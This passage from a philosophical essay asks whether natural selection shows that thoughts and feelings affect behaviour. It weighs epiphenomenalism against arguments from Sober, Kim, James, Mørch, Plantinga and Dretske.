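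Drijvers, Small and Skipper object, in a letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, that language involves regions all over the brain, so a quiet "language network" in the scans does not show that language is absent. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), a brain-imaging study of native signers, raises another objection. Psychologists call a test non-verbal if it uses pictures, but someone who arranges pictures into a story may be telling it silently. Neither objection explains how S.A. and G.S. could reason so well, since they had lost most of the grammar that silent sentences would need. But they are only two people, as Kean and her colleagues acknowledge, explaining that such profound aphasia is rare.

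Lupyan and colleagues point out that some other people with aphasia do badly on reasoning tests that use no words, and some struggle to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas as well, so language and reasoning may both suffer even if neither depends on the other. One person who has lost language but still reasons normally is therefore better evidence about whether reasoning depends on language than many people who have lost both.

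A better objection is that S.A. and G.S. had used language for decades before they lost it, so they may have needed it to learn to reason even if they no longer need it. Lupyan and his co-authors cite deaf children who grew up without a sign language and had difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that such children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes and relations, though some of these abilities develop late. Language evidently helps children learn to think, partly because other people can then tell them things, but at least some complex thought develops without it.

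Animals provide evidence that some thinking about absent things is much older than language. Corballis describes an experiment in which rats learned which of 36 places in an open space held a reward. Certain cells in a rat's brain fire when the rat is in particular places. Before a rat set off for the reward from a new starting point, these cells fired in the order of the route it was about to take, even if it had never taken that route before. Corballis suggests that the rat was imagining the journey. That may credit the rat with too much, but its brain did represent places where it was not, and these matched where it then went. However, Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, doubts that there is good evidence that creatures without language reason with symbols for logical words such as "or" and "not".

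Language and abstract thought seem to be separate capacities in adults, though a child who lacks one will have trouble developing the other fully. Fedorenko and colleagues suspect that they evolved side by side, because several networks in the human brain have expanded, including those for solving problems and for understanding other people.

### How much of each ability the argument covers

The selection argument has good premises in the case of language, but people still dispute whether the thinking that goes with the words matters as well as the words. If language first benefited Prometheus through his private thoughts, the benefit came entirely from the thinking or the brain process behind it. If the benefit came from conversation, it depended on listeners understanding what they heard, since a sister who took "the far spring" to mean the near one would have gone to the wrong place.

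The way the parts of language fit together is weak evidence that selection favoured abstract thought, because the ability to plan is largely separate from language. The best substitute is evidence that planning was useful to people who lived as the Yanomamö hunters do. That evidence is less exact, but it makes it likely that selection favoured reasoning about causes, absent things and other people's intentions. It does not show that selection favoured mathematics, philosophy or formal logic, which few people practised until long after the capacity for abstract thought had spread.

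Mathematics may still affect behaviour despite this limit. If mathematicians reuse the ability hunters use to work out where an armadillo is, then someone who accepts that the hunters' reasoning guided their digging has no evolutionary reason to deny that an engineer's calculations guide the building of a bridge. We can also observe that when the engineer finds a mistake in her figures, she changes the drawings and the builders use thicker steel.

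## Could selection favour the brain process while the thought does nothing?

An epiphenomenalist can accept the story of the engineer who finds a mistake in her figures and has the builders use thicker steel. On this account, as in the umbrella example, one process in her brain produces both the thought that the beam is too thin and the further process that moves her hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a diagram of this kind, in which P1, P2 and P3 are brain events, M is the thought, and each arrow means "causes":

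```
M
↑
P1  →  P2  →  P3  →  ...  →  she changes the drawing
```

On this view, the thought M causes nothing. The brain process P1 produces P2 by itself, so natural selection can favour P1 for its effects. Hunters whose brains went through the right processes found more armadillos and raised more children. If a law of nature guarantees that processes like P1 produce thoughts like M, the hunters' descendants have the thoughts too, much as Jackson's polar bear has a heavy coat because selection favoured a warm coat and warm coats are heavy.

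The epiphenomenalist's strongest reply is that selection could favour the brain process while the thought does nothing. It is the strongest because it rejects only one premise of the selection argument, that the capacity for thought affects behaviour solely through people's thoughts.

### "She would not have done it otherwise"

The engineer would have left the drawing alone if she had not thought the beam was too thin, but this doesn't show that the thought made her change it. As with the umbrella, the same is true on the epiphenomenalist's diagram, since M would normally be missing only if P1 were, and without P1 there would be no P2. The falling barometer is similar, but there we can tell that it doesn't cause the storm, because the storm would still come if someone held the needle in place.

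Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober discuss a test of this kind on mice. The length of a mouse's tail depends on its parents' genes. Cutting off the parents' tails changes neither their genes nor their offspring's tails, so the parents' tails and the offspring's tails are separate effects of the same genes. Nobody can do the corresponding experiment on the engineer, which would be to remove her thought and leave P1 exactly as it was.

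Epiphenomenalists can point to some acts that begin before the experience, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove before feeling the pain. This shows that pain isn't necessary for such a movement, though it may still cause others. The reflex is also a poor model for the engineer, who may think about the beam for a whole morning before she changes anything.

Another argument for epiphenomenalism comes from the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who noted that even a simple sensation goes with very complicated nerve processes. Behaviour needs complicated nerve processes too, so it may seem unnecessary to suppose that a simple sensation comes in between and produces something more complicated than itself. This argument has some force for the pink of an afterimage, but less for the thought that a beam will bend under a certain load, because that thought is itself complicated.

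### Small balls and green balls

The epiphenomenalist's reply relies on Sober's 1984 distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes the child's toy he used to explain it. The toy has stacked platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. A child puts balls of different sizes on the top platform and shakes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. There is selection *of* both small balls and green balls, but selection only *for* being small, because a small red ball would also have fallen through and a large green one would have stuck.

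According to *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010), there is selection *for* a trait if and only if the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection *of* a trait if organisms that have it do better on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. When animals with hearts replaced animals without them, there was selection *of* both pumping and noise, but selection *for* pumping only.

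Luque points out that the toy is a poor model of selection in one respect. If some birds on an island with plenty of food breed faster than the others, their share of the population grows even if no bird dies young. But there is still selection for whatever makes them breed faster, so the distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" doesn't depend on the toy. In these terms, the epiphenomenalist says there was selection for P1 but only selection of M.

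The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that the distinction makes sense when two traits always occur together. He and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the doubt into an attack on Darwinism in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober sets out their argument in roughly these steps:

1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain claims about what would otherwise have happened must be true. For example, if the two had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
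2. Such claims could be true only if selection were an agent with purposes, or if there were laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait is useful depends too much on circumstances.
5. Therefore it is false that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

If Fodor were right, the selection argument would fail, because nobody could truly say that selection favoured thought for its effects. The epiphenomenalist's reply would face the same problem, because it depends on the claim that selection favoured the brain process and not the thought that always accompanies it.

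In *It Got Eaten*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith answers with the example of a species whose members differ in skin colour. The inherited process that sets an animal's skin colour also sets the colour of an internal part that nobody normally sees. A predator spots an animal whose skin stands out against its background, and eats it. The outer colour led to the animal's death and the inner colour did not, even though the two always go together. The same can be true of a thousand animals. The survivors' inner colour spreads, but it is "just along for the ride". Selection doesn't have to detect the difference between the colours, because it consists only of these lives and deaths.

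Fodor accepted that a drinker can find out whether whisky or ice makes him tipsy by having each without the other. Sober replies that biologists do the same with traits, for instance by disabling one of two genes that normally occur together. They can also compare species. Fodor had asked whether it helps polar bears to be white or to be the colour of their surroundings. Simon Blackburn replied in a letter to the London Review of Books that ptarmigan and mountain hares answer this, because they change colour with the seasons and being white helps only where the surroundings are white.

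Godfrey-Smith and Sober seem to me right that there are facts about what selection was for. That restores both the selection argument and the reply to it. Experiments cannot separate a thought from its brain process, and no other species has the process without the thought, as far as anyone can tell. That leaves Godfrey-Smith's method of tracing how each trait is involved in the animal's life. A scientist who traces the engineer's act will find only nerve cells acting on one another, and the epiphenomenalist will conclude that the thought accompanied this activity without affecting anything.

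The conclusion that M is idle may be too quick, because it depends on M being distinct from P1. A scientist who traced the predator's meal in enough detail would find light, pigment molecules and cells in the predator's eye, but not the colour of the skin as a further item alongside the pigment. This doesn't show that the colour was idle, because the skin has its colour by having that pigment.

### Kim's exclusion argument

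Many philosophers believe that thoughts are neither separate from the brain nor identical with any one kind of brain process. People and sharks can both be hungry, although their brains differ greatly, so hunger cannot be the same thing as a particular pattern of activity in a human brain. According to these philosophers, thoughts depend on brain processes as a printed picture of the Mona Lisa depends on the dots of ink. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this position implies that thoughts have no effects.

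The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents his argument as a conflict between four principles. With its example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one, the conflict runs as follows:

1. Jennie's wanting a peach causes her to reach for it.
2. Her reaching is a physical event, so by causal closure it has a sufficient physical cause, which is a process in her brain.
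3. Her wanting depends on that process but is distinct from it.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else happening at the same time also causes it, except where independent causes converge, as when a lit match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.
5. Her wanting and the brain process are not independent, so this is not one of the exceptions.
6. Therefore her wanting does not cause her to reach, which contradicts step 1.

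One of the first four steps must be false. Epiphenomenalists reject step 1. Interactionists, who believe that non-physical thoughts act on the body, reject step 2. Kim rejected step 3 because he thought the only way to keep mental causes was to identify them with physical ones.

Others reject step 4. When a boxer hits a punching bag, both his fist and his knuckles move it. They are not independent causes, but nobody concludes that the fist does nothing. Kim replied that step 4 is about such cases, in which one supposed cause depends on another. The boxer example makes step 4 hard to accept, but step 4 may be false without step 1 being true. A thought may always accompany its brain process and still do nothing, as a shadow accompanies a moving object without moving it.

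### Would hearts and genes do nothing either?

Critics of Kim object that his reasoning applies to more than thoughts. The process in Jennie's brain consists of chemical events, and these are sufficient to make her reach. If dependent causes compete, the chemical events should exclude the brain process, and the movements of particles should then exclude the chemical events. Ned Block has pointed out that if physics has no lowest level, this reasoning implies that nothing causes anything. Even if there is a lowest level, hearts would not pump blood, because their cells or molecules would do it instead, and genes would have no effects on bodies. We could not then say that selection favoured hearts because they pump blood.

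The objection also threatens the epiphenomenalist's reply, which needs P1 to be a cause. P1 is an event in a great many nerve cells, so anyone who uses Kim's argument to show that M does nothing has to explain why the molecules in those cells don't exclude P1 in the same way. Dualists, who believe that thoughts or feelings are not physical, can say that a heart is just cells in a certain arrangement, whereas a thought is something extra that the brain produces. Someone who thinks that thoughts depend on the brain as the picture depends on the dots can't give this explanation.

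Kim denied that his argument also deprives ordinary objects, such as tables and hearts, of their causal powers. He argued that a table weighing ten kilograms makes a scale read ten, which neither its six-kilogram top nor its four-kilogram pedestal can do, so the whole has a power that no part has. His critics answered that the top and the pedestal can do it together. The scale does not read twenty, so the table and its parts are not separate contributors. Kim's other answer was to identify the table with its parts in their arrangement. One difficulty is that a bicycle seems to remain the same bicycle after someone changes a tyre. If the answer works, though, the heart keeps its causal power because it is identical to its arranged parts, and a thought would keep its power in the same way if it were identical to a brain process.

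Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, question causal closure instead. They argue that physical laws describe how a system's state changes but do not specify which things in the system are causes. If so, the fact that one physical state determines the next would not show that only physical states are causes. An epiphenomenalist may reply that thoughts are causes in some sense, but that the brain alone still produces the movement. This reply would matter if selection depended on an especially strict sense of "cause", but it doesn't seem to. The sense in which a heart's pumping causes an animal's survival should be enough for thoughts as well.

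### Type epiphenomenalism

If every thought is a brain event, then thoughts have effects, because brain events do. *Type epiphenomenalism* is the view that mental events are causes, but only through their physical properties. On this view, the engineer's thought would move her hand because of its electrical and chemical properties, and the fact that it is a thought would contribute nothing. Content epiphenomenalism is the same view applied only to one mental property, what a thought is about.

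Many philosophers have argued that Donald Davidson unintentionally committed himself to this view. In 1970 he argued that each mental event is identical with a physical event, that causes and effects fall under laws, and that no laws connect the mental with the physical. If so, the laws that cover the engineer's thought and her movement must be physical. His critics inferred that, on his account, the thought's mental properties have no influence on what it causes.

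The sorting toy fits type epiphenomenalism better than Huxley's view. A single ball is both small and green, just as a single brain event both has a certain electrical pattern and is a thought about a beam. There could then be selection for the pattern but only selection of the thought.

But the ball's colour can be changed without changing its size. Shapiro and Sober argue that mental properties are different, because a belief cannot be taken away while keeping the physical state that amounts to having it, so it makes no sense to ask for an effect of the belief beyond the effects of that state. If they are right, finding no extra effect is not evidence that the belief does nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that removing an objection to the influence of mental properties does not give a reason to believe in it. Two further proposals are meant to provide one.

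### If the thought is the brain process

The simplest proposal is that M is identical to P1. The diagram then needs no arrow from P1 to M, because nothing produces itself, and the arrow from P1 to P2 is also an arrow from M to P2. Selection for the brain process is therefore selection for the thought, just as selection for the heart is selection for the organ that pumps the blood.

People and sharks can both be hungry, though their bodily processes differ. Kim's solution was to identify each hunger with its own bodily process, so that Jennie's hunger is one process and the shark's is another. He thought the two share no property of being hungry, only a concept that we apply to both. His critics reply that Jennie's hunger would then have its effects through its physical properties and never through being hunger, which looks like type epiphenomenalism again. This objection matters less for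 the selection argument, which tries to establish only that Jennie's thought affects her behaviour. That follows if her thought is P1 and P1 moves her hand.

### If having a thought is playing a role

The other proposal, which philosophers call *functionalism*, is an account of what it is to have a thought. On this account, to believe that it will rain is to be in a state that dark skies and weather forecasts tend to produce, and that leads someone to expect wet pavements and to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. Different brain processes can play this role in different people. If P1 plays it in one woman, she believes that it will rain, and there is no further M for P1 to produce.

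A thought that by its nature could have no effects would then be a contradiction, like a poison that could not harm anyone at any dose. A particular thought may still have no effects, just as a bottle of poison may never be opened. Broad's two animals, whose brains are equally complex although only one has a mind, would also be impossible as far as thinking is concerned, because if both brains foresee droughts and plan for them in the same way, both animals think.

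Gabriel Segal has objected that being a belief is a disposition, and that dispositions don't cause anything. A sleeping pill sends people to sleep because of its chemistry, and it sounds empty to add that it does so because it tends to send people to sleep. Sydney Shoemaker's account of mental properties suggests a reply. Suppose the engineer's colleague also believes that the beam is too thin, though his brain realises the belief differently. Each brain state has many causal powers that the other lacks, but they share the ones that matter for changing the drawing. On Shoemaker's view the belief has just these shared powers, so it is reasonable to say that the belief, rather than the details of either brain, made the difference. Kim protested that this assumes the belief has powers, which is what it should prove.

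Natural selection gives some support to Shoemaker. No two of our ancestors had the same brain. If planning helped many of them, it helped because of something their brains had in common, perhaps only that certain states led from signs of a drought to moving camp in time. Biologists often say that selection favours properties that can take many physical forms. Sober (2008), *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, gives the examples of altruism and producing equal numbers of sons and daughters, and biologists have models of when selection will favour each. If there can be selection for altruism, there can also be selection for planning.

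If functionalism is true, having certain effects is part of what makes a state a thought, so thoughts would have effects however they arose. Much of the case against epiphenomenalism about thoughts would then not depend on evolution.

### Why feelings are harder

Functionalism is less convincing for feelings. Pain also has a role, since injury tends to cause it and it is followed by wincing, crying out and avoiding whatever did the damage. But someone can know all this and still wonder why a state with that role should hurt. By contrast, once we know that a woman's state leads her to expect rain, to tell others to expect it and to be surprised if it stays dry, there is little left to ask about whether she believes that it will rain. Kim himself recognised that pains, itches and tastes resist functionalist treatment.

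This is why modern epiphenomenalists mostly confine themselves to feelings. In *Consciousness does not cause your actions*, Yetter-Chappell combines a version of causal closure with the claim that consciousness is something more than the physical. Her main examples are hunger and the pain of touching a hot pan. She compares the brain to Lego and says that no number of pieces put together will ever become the feeling of pain, and at best they might give rise to it. The same claim is much less obvious for a thought, such as expecting rain.

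Yetter-Chappell's argument would also apply to whatever it feels like to think that a beam is too thin. That feeling might have no effects even though the thought has large ones.

### A being that thinks but never acts

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) presents a hard case for functionalism. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who take a deep interest in the weather. They have beliefs and hopes about it, but they cannot move or speak and are not even disposed to. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story is a successful counterexample to the view that wanting something is being disposed to act. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, broadly sympathises with separating desire from the disposition to act, and explains that Strawson means overt, public behaviour, not mental actions such as doing arithmetic in one's head.

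The story of the Weather Watchers, who think but never act, seems to involve no contradiction. The functionalist therefore does better to say that a state can be a thought because of its role in inference, even if it never helps produce overt behaviour. A Weather Watcher who sees clouds gathering expects rain by the evening, compares it with last week's rain and hopes that it will stop before sunset. Each of these thoughts affects the next. If the creature's supposed belief in rain led to no expectations, and it were not surprised when the day stayed dry, it would be doubtful that it believed it would rain.

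Functionalism rules out thoughts that have no effects at all, but not thoughts that affect only other thoughts. If a Weather Watcher's thoughts are processes in its brain, they have physical effects there, so Huxley's view is false of it, but its thoughts still don't affect its behaviour. The conclusion that human thoughts affect behaviour also requires that human reasoning be connected to action, which is a fact about people and does not follow from the meaning of "thought". A Weather Watcher's ability to think could have spread only by drift or as a by-product, whereas selection could have favoured planning in our ancestors, as in Chomsky's Prometheus, only if the plans led to action.

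### Are epiphenomenalism's rivals any better off?

James argued that if pleasure and pain had no effects, it would be a mystery why harmful things mostly feel bad. Philosophers often take this argument to support both physicalism, the view that feelings are physical, and interactionism, the view that they are non-physical but affect the body. Corabi thinks this is a gross oversimplification, and that if the argument works at all, it works against every form of dualism, including interactionism.

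Robinson agrees with him about the difficulty for interactionism, which is that the laws connecting feelings with behaviour could have been different. Under different laws, creatures could find burns delightful and food horrible, but delight would make them withdraw and horror would make them approach. They would keep away from fire and eat well, as we do, so selection would not work against them. Interactionism and selection therefore explain why burns hurt only if one also assumes that the laws are the ones we have.

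Physicalists have to accept the match between harm and bad feelings without an explanation, much as epiphenomenalists do. Physicalism seems to avoid the problem because, if unpleasantness is a certain brain process, it could not have been anything else, as water could not have been anything but H2O. But nobody can tell just by thinking which process it is. For all anyone could have known beforehand, the process that makes us pull back from fire might have turned out to be pleasure. Corabi raises this difficulty too.

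Robinson accepts that physicalism shares the difficulty but thinks Corabi has misdescribed the evidence. Corabi wants to describe it so precisely that one exact type of cut goes with one exact sensation and one exact movement. Robinson replies that selection would never lead us to expect such details. Once an injury is unpleasant enough for an animal to avoid it, there is little selective pressure towards any exact degree of unpleasantness. The fact that needs explaining is the general match between injury, sensation and movement, and epiphenomenalists must either explain it or show that their rivals can't.

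Corabi's difficulty for physicalism is about feelings, and it is less serious for thoughts if functionalism is true of them. We can imagine burns feeling delightful to creatures who avoid fire. It is much harder to imagine creatures who want to stay unhurt and always run from fire because they believe it is safe. A state that regularly made them run would not be the belief that fire is safe.

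## If thoughts did nothing, why would their content fit what we do?

Jackson's polar bear shows how a useless trait can spread, but the weight of its coat does not have to match anything. Thoughts and feelings fit what happens to people and what they do. Burns hurt, for example, and people who intend to open a door usually open it. An epiphenomenalist can explain why people have thoughts and feelings at all by calling them by-products of useful brain processes, but still has to explain why they fit people's circumstances and actions.

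James raised this problem for feelings. He observed that starvation, suffocation, wounds and poison are disagreeable, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. An animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water, he wrote, would live for four or five minutes. But if feelings didn't affect behaviour, an animal could find every breath agony, breathe normally anyway, and have as many offspring as the others. James admitted many exceptions, such as the pleasure some people take in being drunk, but he thought they all concerned experiences that are not vital or not universal.

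### How closely pains match injuries

Klein thinks that epiphenomenalists have answered James too quickly by saying that feelings are by-products. He limits James's argument to the pleasures and pains that go with staying alive, and gives three reasons to think selection shaped them: the pattern of these feelings is innate, systematically linked to brain states that register harm or benefit, and the same in practically everyone.

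James took much of his evidence from Grant Allen's *Physiological Aesthetics* (1877). Allen catalogued pains ranging from chapped lips to passing a gallstone. Almost everyone finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair, and the worse pain usually goes with the more dangerous injury. Klein adds that the kind of feeling matches what the body needs. People who are dehydrated want water, and people whose blood is low in sodium crave salt. He takes this precision to be a sign of adaptation, like the triggerplant's.

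The comparison with the triggerplant has a weakness. Plants inherited columns of different lengths, so selection had variation to act on. But an epiphenomenalist thinks that a law of nature links each brain state to its feeling, and that this law is the same for every animal. Selection cannot change the law, so it can only favour animals whose brains produce a stronger alarm for a broken leg than for a pulled hair, because those animals look after their legs. If stronger alarms produce worse pains under the law, Allen's whole pattern follows.

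So a single law could account for much of the precision that impresses Klein. But the law still has to link stronger alarms to greater pain. If it had linked them to greater delight, every animal would have behaved exactly as it did, even though breaking a leg would have felt good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robinson replies to James by distinguishing two systems in the brain. Events in the sensory systems let an animal tell one thing from another, which helps it plan. Events in the reward system make it continue or repeat what it is doing, or stop and avoid doing it again. The two have to work together, so that the sensory event for a burn comes with the reward-system event for stopping. Selection can favour this combination because all these events affect behaviour. Robinson adds that the word "pleasure" refers, in any possible world, to the conscious effect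 of the reward events that lead to repetition. Pleasure accompanies useful activities, then, because those are the activities animals repeat.

The first part of this reply explains why burning and stopping go together, but the second part only settles what to call the feeling. Suppose the reward events had produced the feeling we now get from a burn. Robinson's account would call that feeling "pleasure", but James would still want to know why eating felt the way a burn does now. Robinson has a stronger point when he says that interactionists and physicalists cannot explain the match either.

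### The woman who had never felt pain

Mørch accepts this criticism of the usual alternatives to epiphenomenalism. Physicalists and interactionists can add that pain in particular causes avoidance. But an epiphenomenalist can equally add that pain is a by-product of whatever causes avoidance, so neither side gains an advantage.

She doesn't think we should attribute the match to luck, because too many other arrangements were possible. We might have felt pain when eating, or when hearing ordinary background noise. It also doesn't help to say that we could not have been here to notice any other arrangement, because creatures whose feelings didn't match would have behaved and survived as we have, and would have been there to experience the mismatch.

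Mørch's solution is that pain makes people try to avoid it simply because of how it feels. She calls this the phenomenal powers view and supports it with a thought experiment in which Maya, born unable to feel pain and raised in isolation, knows only that pain is an experience that goes with certain bodily states. Maya is cured and then steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya would know at once that anyone who feels this will try to get away from it, unless they have some other motive. By contrast, nobody could tell from a single look at a stone how fast it would fall. If Mørch is right, we don't need a separate law linking each feeling to its effects, because the effects follow from the feelings themselves. Selection would then favour animals that feel pain when something harms them.

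People sometimes put up with pain, as when they clean a wound, but they have other motives for doing so. A harder case is pain asymbolia, in which people report pain that does not bother them. Mørch replies that their pain lacks the unpleasant part of ordinary pain and so does not feel the same.

Maya may also be relying on past experience when she steps on the nail and makes her prediction. Unless she has never been hungry or sick, she already knows what people do about unpleasant feelings. To rule this out, the story would have to be about someone who had never felt anything unpleasant, and it is much harder to be confident about what that person would predict.

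Wright (2023), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James's argument against Robinson but argues that Mørch's version is incomplete because the self must have causal powers too. This has some appeal, since it is the person who moves away from a fire, not the pain. But it also adds a second thing whose influence on the body must be reconciled with causal closure. Mørch recognises that her view fits poorly with physicalism. She suggests combining it with Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only what matter does, while its intrinsic nature is experience or something like it.

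The argument has supporters outside philosophy. In *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2025) writes that if consciousness had no causal influence, it would be implausibly fine-tuned, consisting of attractions and aversions that seem to motivate the organism but never do. He concludes that physics may be incomplete, and mentions a proposal to look for deviations from quantum theory on a quantum computer. This experiment would at least provide a test, which the philosophical versions of the argument lack.

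### Thoughts that fit

People's beliefs about their surroundings are mostly true, and their intentions mostly match what they do next. When the sky is dark, the woman with the umbrella believes it will rain, and when she intends to pick up the umbrella, her hand closes on it.

The epiphenomenalist's causal diagram allows the brain process that makes someone grasp an umbrella to produce the thought that seven is a prime number. If the laws linking brains to thoughts worked like that in some population, its members would still take umbrellas on the same days as we do, have as many children and say the same things. A woman would explain that she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain, even though the only thought in her mind was about prime numbers.

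According to Mørch, the philosopher Philip Goff calls the corresponding puzzle "cognitive fine-tuning". He assumes that there is something it feels like to have a thought, and finds it an extraordinary coincidence that thoughts are related to one another and to actions in rationally appropriate ways. He suggests three possible explanations: God arranged it, the laws of nature favour what is valuable, or people have a basic capacity to respond to reasons. Mørch wonders whether her own view might offer a fourth, that thoughts produce rational effects because of how they feel. She does not press the suggestion, because what it feels like to have a thought is elusive. Someone who learned what it feels like to think that a beam is too thin could hardly predict from the feeling alone that an engineer would change a drawing.

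### Plantinga's tiger

Plantinga's argument about evolution concerns the first kind of match, between beliefs and the world. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, he argues against naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God. He claims that if naturalism and evolution are both true, our thinking is probably not reliable, where "reliable" means that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. He calls this Darwin's doubt, after a letter in which Darwin asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

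If the content of beliefs has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot favour true beliefs, and Plantinga thinks it would then be unlikely that most beliefs were true. But he also argues that usefulness doesn't guarantee truth even if content does affect behaviour. In his example, a prehistoric man called Paul sensibly runs away from a hungry tiger. Paul may want to live and believe that the tiger is dangerous. But he would also run away if he wanted to be eaten, thought this tiger unlikely to eat him, and went to look for a better prospect. He would do the same if he took the tiger for a large, friendly cat, wanted to pet it, and believed that the way to pet it was to run away from it.

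Plantinga then makes some rough estimates, while admitting that the idea of a precise calculation is laughable. He puts the probability that content affects behaviour, given naturalism and evolution, at 0.3. If it does, he allows a probability of 0.9 that our thinking is reliable. If it doesn't, he suggests 0.2. The overall probability is then

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41.

He concludes that anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including those two.

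Most people are far surer that their beliefs about tigers and water are generally true than they are of any theory about content. If we take the reliability of our beliefs as evidence, applying Bayes' theorem to Plantinga's estimates raises the probability that content affects behaviour from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. So a naturalist who accepts those estimates need not distrust her own mind and can conclude that content probably affects behaviour. This is James's argument applied to thoughts, and it depends on the estimate of 0.2 for the probability that beliefs would be mostly true even if their content had no effects.

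### Zebras and machine guns

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, doubt that anyone can say what this probability is. In some populations, resistance to malaria is correlated with anaemia because the same gene produces both. A belief and an action with a common cause in the brain may be correlated in the same way, but we cannot work out from the theory of evolution alone how often such beliefs would be true.

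This is a good reply to the claim that the probability must be low, but it doesn't answer James's question. A common cause would ensure that the same thought always goes with the same act, but not that the thought is about the act. Malaria causes anaemia, but anaemia isn't about malaria. In the imaginary population, thoughts of prime numbers always accompany the use of umbrellas, even though they have nothing to do with umbrellas.

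Fitelson and Sober's reply to the tiger example is more damaging. They point out that zebras do not shoot lions with machine guns, although this would work better than running away. Selection can act only on variants that arise, and Plantinga's are merely conceivable. Nobody has shown that our ancestors included people with Paul's strange combinations of beliefs and desires.

There is also reason to doubt that such people could have survived for long, because each new situation needs another mistake that happens to cancel out the others. Paul's mistakes cancel out when he meets a tiger. But if he wants to be eaten, he also needs a false belief that keeps him away from crocodiles, and if he thinks that running away is how to pet animals, he will never manage to pet a dog.

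Plantinga responds to this problem by proposing that Paul's mistakes might be systematic. Perhaps he believes that everything around him is a witch, so that his thoughts are all like "that witch is about to pounce". Nearly all of his beliefs would then be false, strictly speaking, yet he would survive. But he would still be right about where the witch is, how big its teeth are and what it is about to do. Only the part of the thought that does not guide his actions would be false. This is what we would expect if selection favours accuracy where it matters, and it allows for many false beliefs about things like witches. Fitelson and Sober similarly think evolution makes it unsurprising that people are better at judging practical matters than at philosophy or theoretical science.

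Another of Plantinga's arguments is directed at people who identify a belief's content with a property of the brain. On this view content does affect behaviour, but he says the brain property would be equally useful whether the belief was true or false, so each belief would have an even chance of being true. If a creature had 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters of them were true would be less than 10^(−58).

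However, beliefs are not independent. The same eyes and memory produce thousands of them, and eyes that are right about the position of one tree will probably be right about the next. It also doesn't follow that truth is irrelevant to success. Fitelson and Sober compare truth to a barometer reading. A low reading makes rain more likely, even though it adds no information about rain once we know that a storm is coming. In the same way, true beliefs could be much more likely than false ones to produce useful behaviour, even if a belief's truth might add no information once we know that it did so.

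They also question whether doubting that our minds are reliable should make us doubt all our beliefs. Even if evolution gave us reason to deny that nine tenths of our beliefs are true, half of them might still be true, and people may have other grounds for trusting their own minds. Plantinga replied in *Probability and defeaters* (2003). He conceded an error in a preliminary argument that evolution and naturalism are probably not both true, but maintained that the main argument was unaffected. Neels, in *Interpreting the probabilities in Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism*, contends that Plantinga's other views restrict what he can mean by "probability" and so limit how widely the argument applies.

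### Why a thirsty man walks south

Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, offers a way to raise the 0.2. If a man badly wants water, and a brain state combined with this desire typically makes him walk five miles south, Law thinks this alone makes it likely that the state is the belief that there is water five miles south, and very unlikely that it is the belief that there is water to the north or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. Behaviour need not determine the content completely. Law compares having a certain content to a status that a state earns by collecting points, some from the behaviour it causes and others from elsewhere.

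If the water is to the south, the man lives and his belief was probably true, but if it is to the north, he dies and his belief was probably false. Selection therefore tends to favour people with true beliefs. Law points out that this holds even if the man's nerve cells would have moved his legs the same way whatever the belief was about. So beliefs would mostly match the world even if content epiphenomenalism were true.

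Law's argument assumes that the man wants water. A man who hated water and believed it was to the north would also walk south, but he would not drink when he arrived. If we observe enough of what a person does, such alternative explanations become very far-fetched. Law says that this connection between content and behaviour seems intuitively obvious to many people, including people who reject functionalism, and that Plantinga has not ruled it out, but he does not claim to have proved it.

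If he is right, the match between thoughts and actions is weaker evidence than the match between pains and injuries. If a state counts as a thought about the spring partly because it sends thirsty people there, the match needs no further explanation.

This helps the content epiphenomenalist, who accepts that thoughts cause behaviour, but not Huxley, because a state that gets its content partly from the behaviour it causes must cause some behaviour.

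### What the state indicates

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show that the content of thoughts contributes to behaviour. His account begins with the idea that one state indicates another if, in normal background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. Smoke indicates fire in this sense, and certain brain states indicate things in an animal's surroundings.

Suppose a young bird has a brain state that occurs only when a striped caterpillar is in view. At first the state has no particular effect. The bird eats a few striped caterpillars and is sick each time, and learning connects the state to the muscles that turn the bird away. This connection forms because the state indicates striped caterpillars; a state that indicated green ones would not have helped the bird avoid striped ones. Dretske holds that the state thereby acquires the *function* of indicating striped caterpillars,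 which makes it a representation and allows it to be wrong. If a striped twig later triggers the state, the bird has mistaken the twig for a caterpillar.

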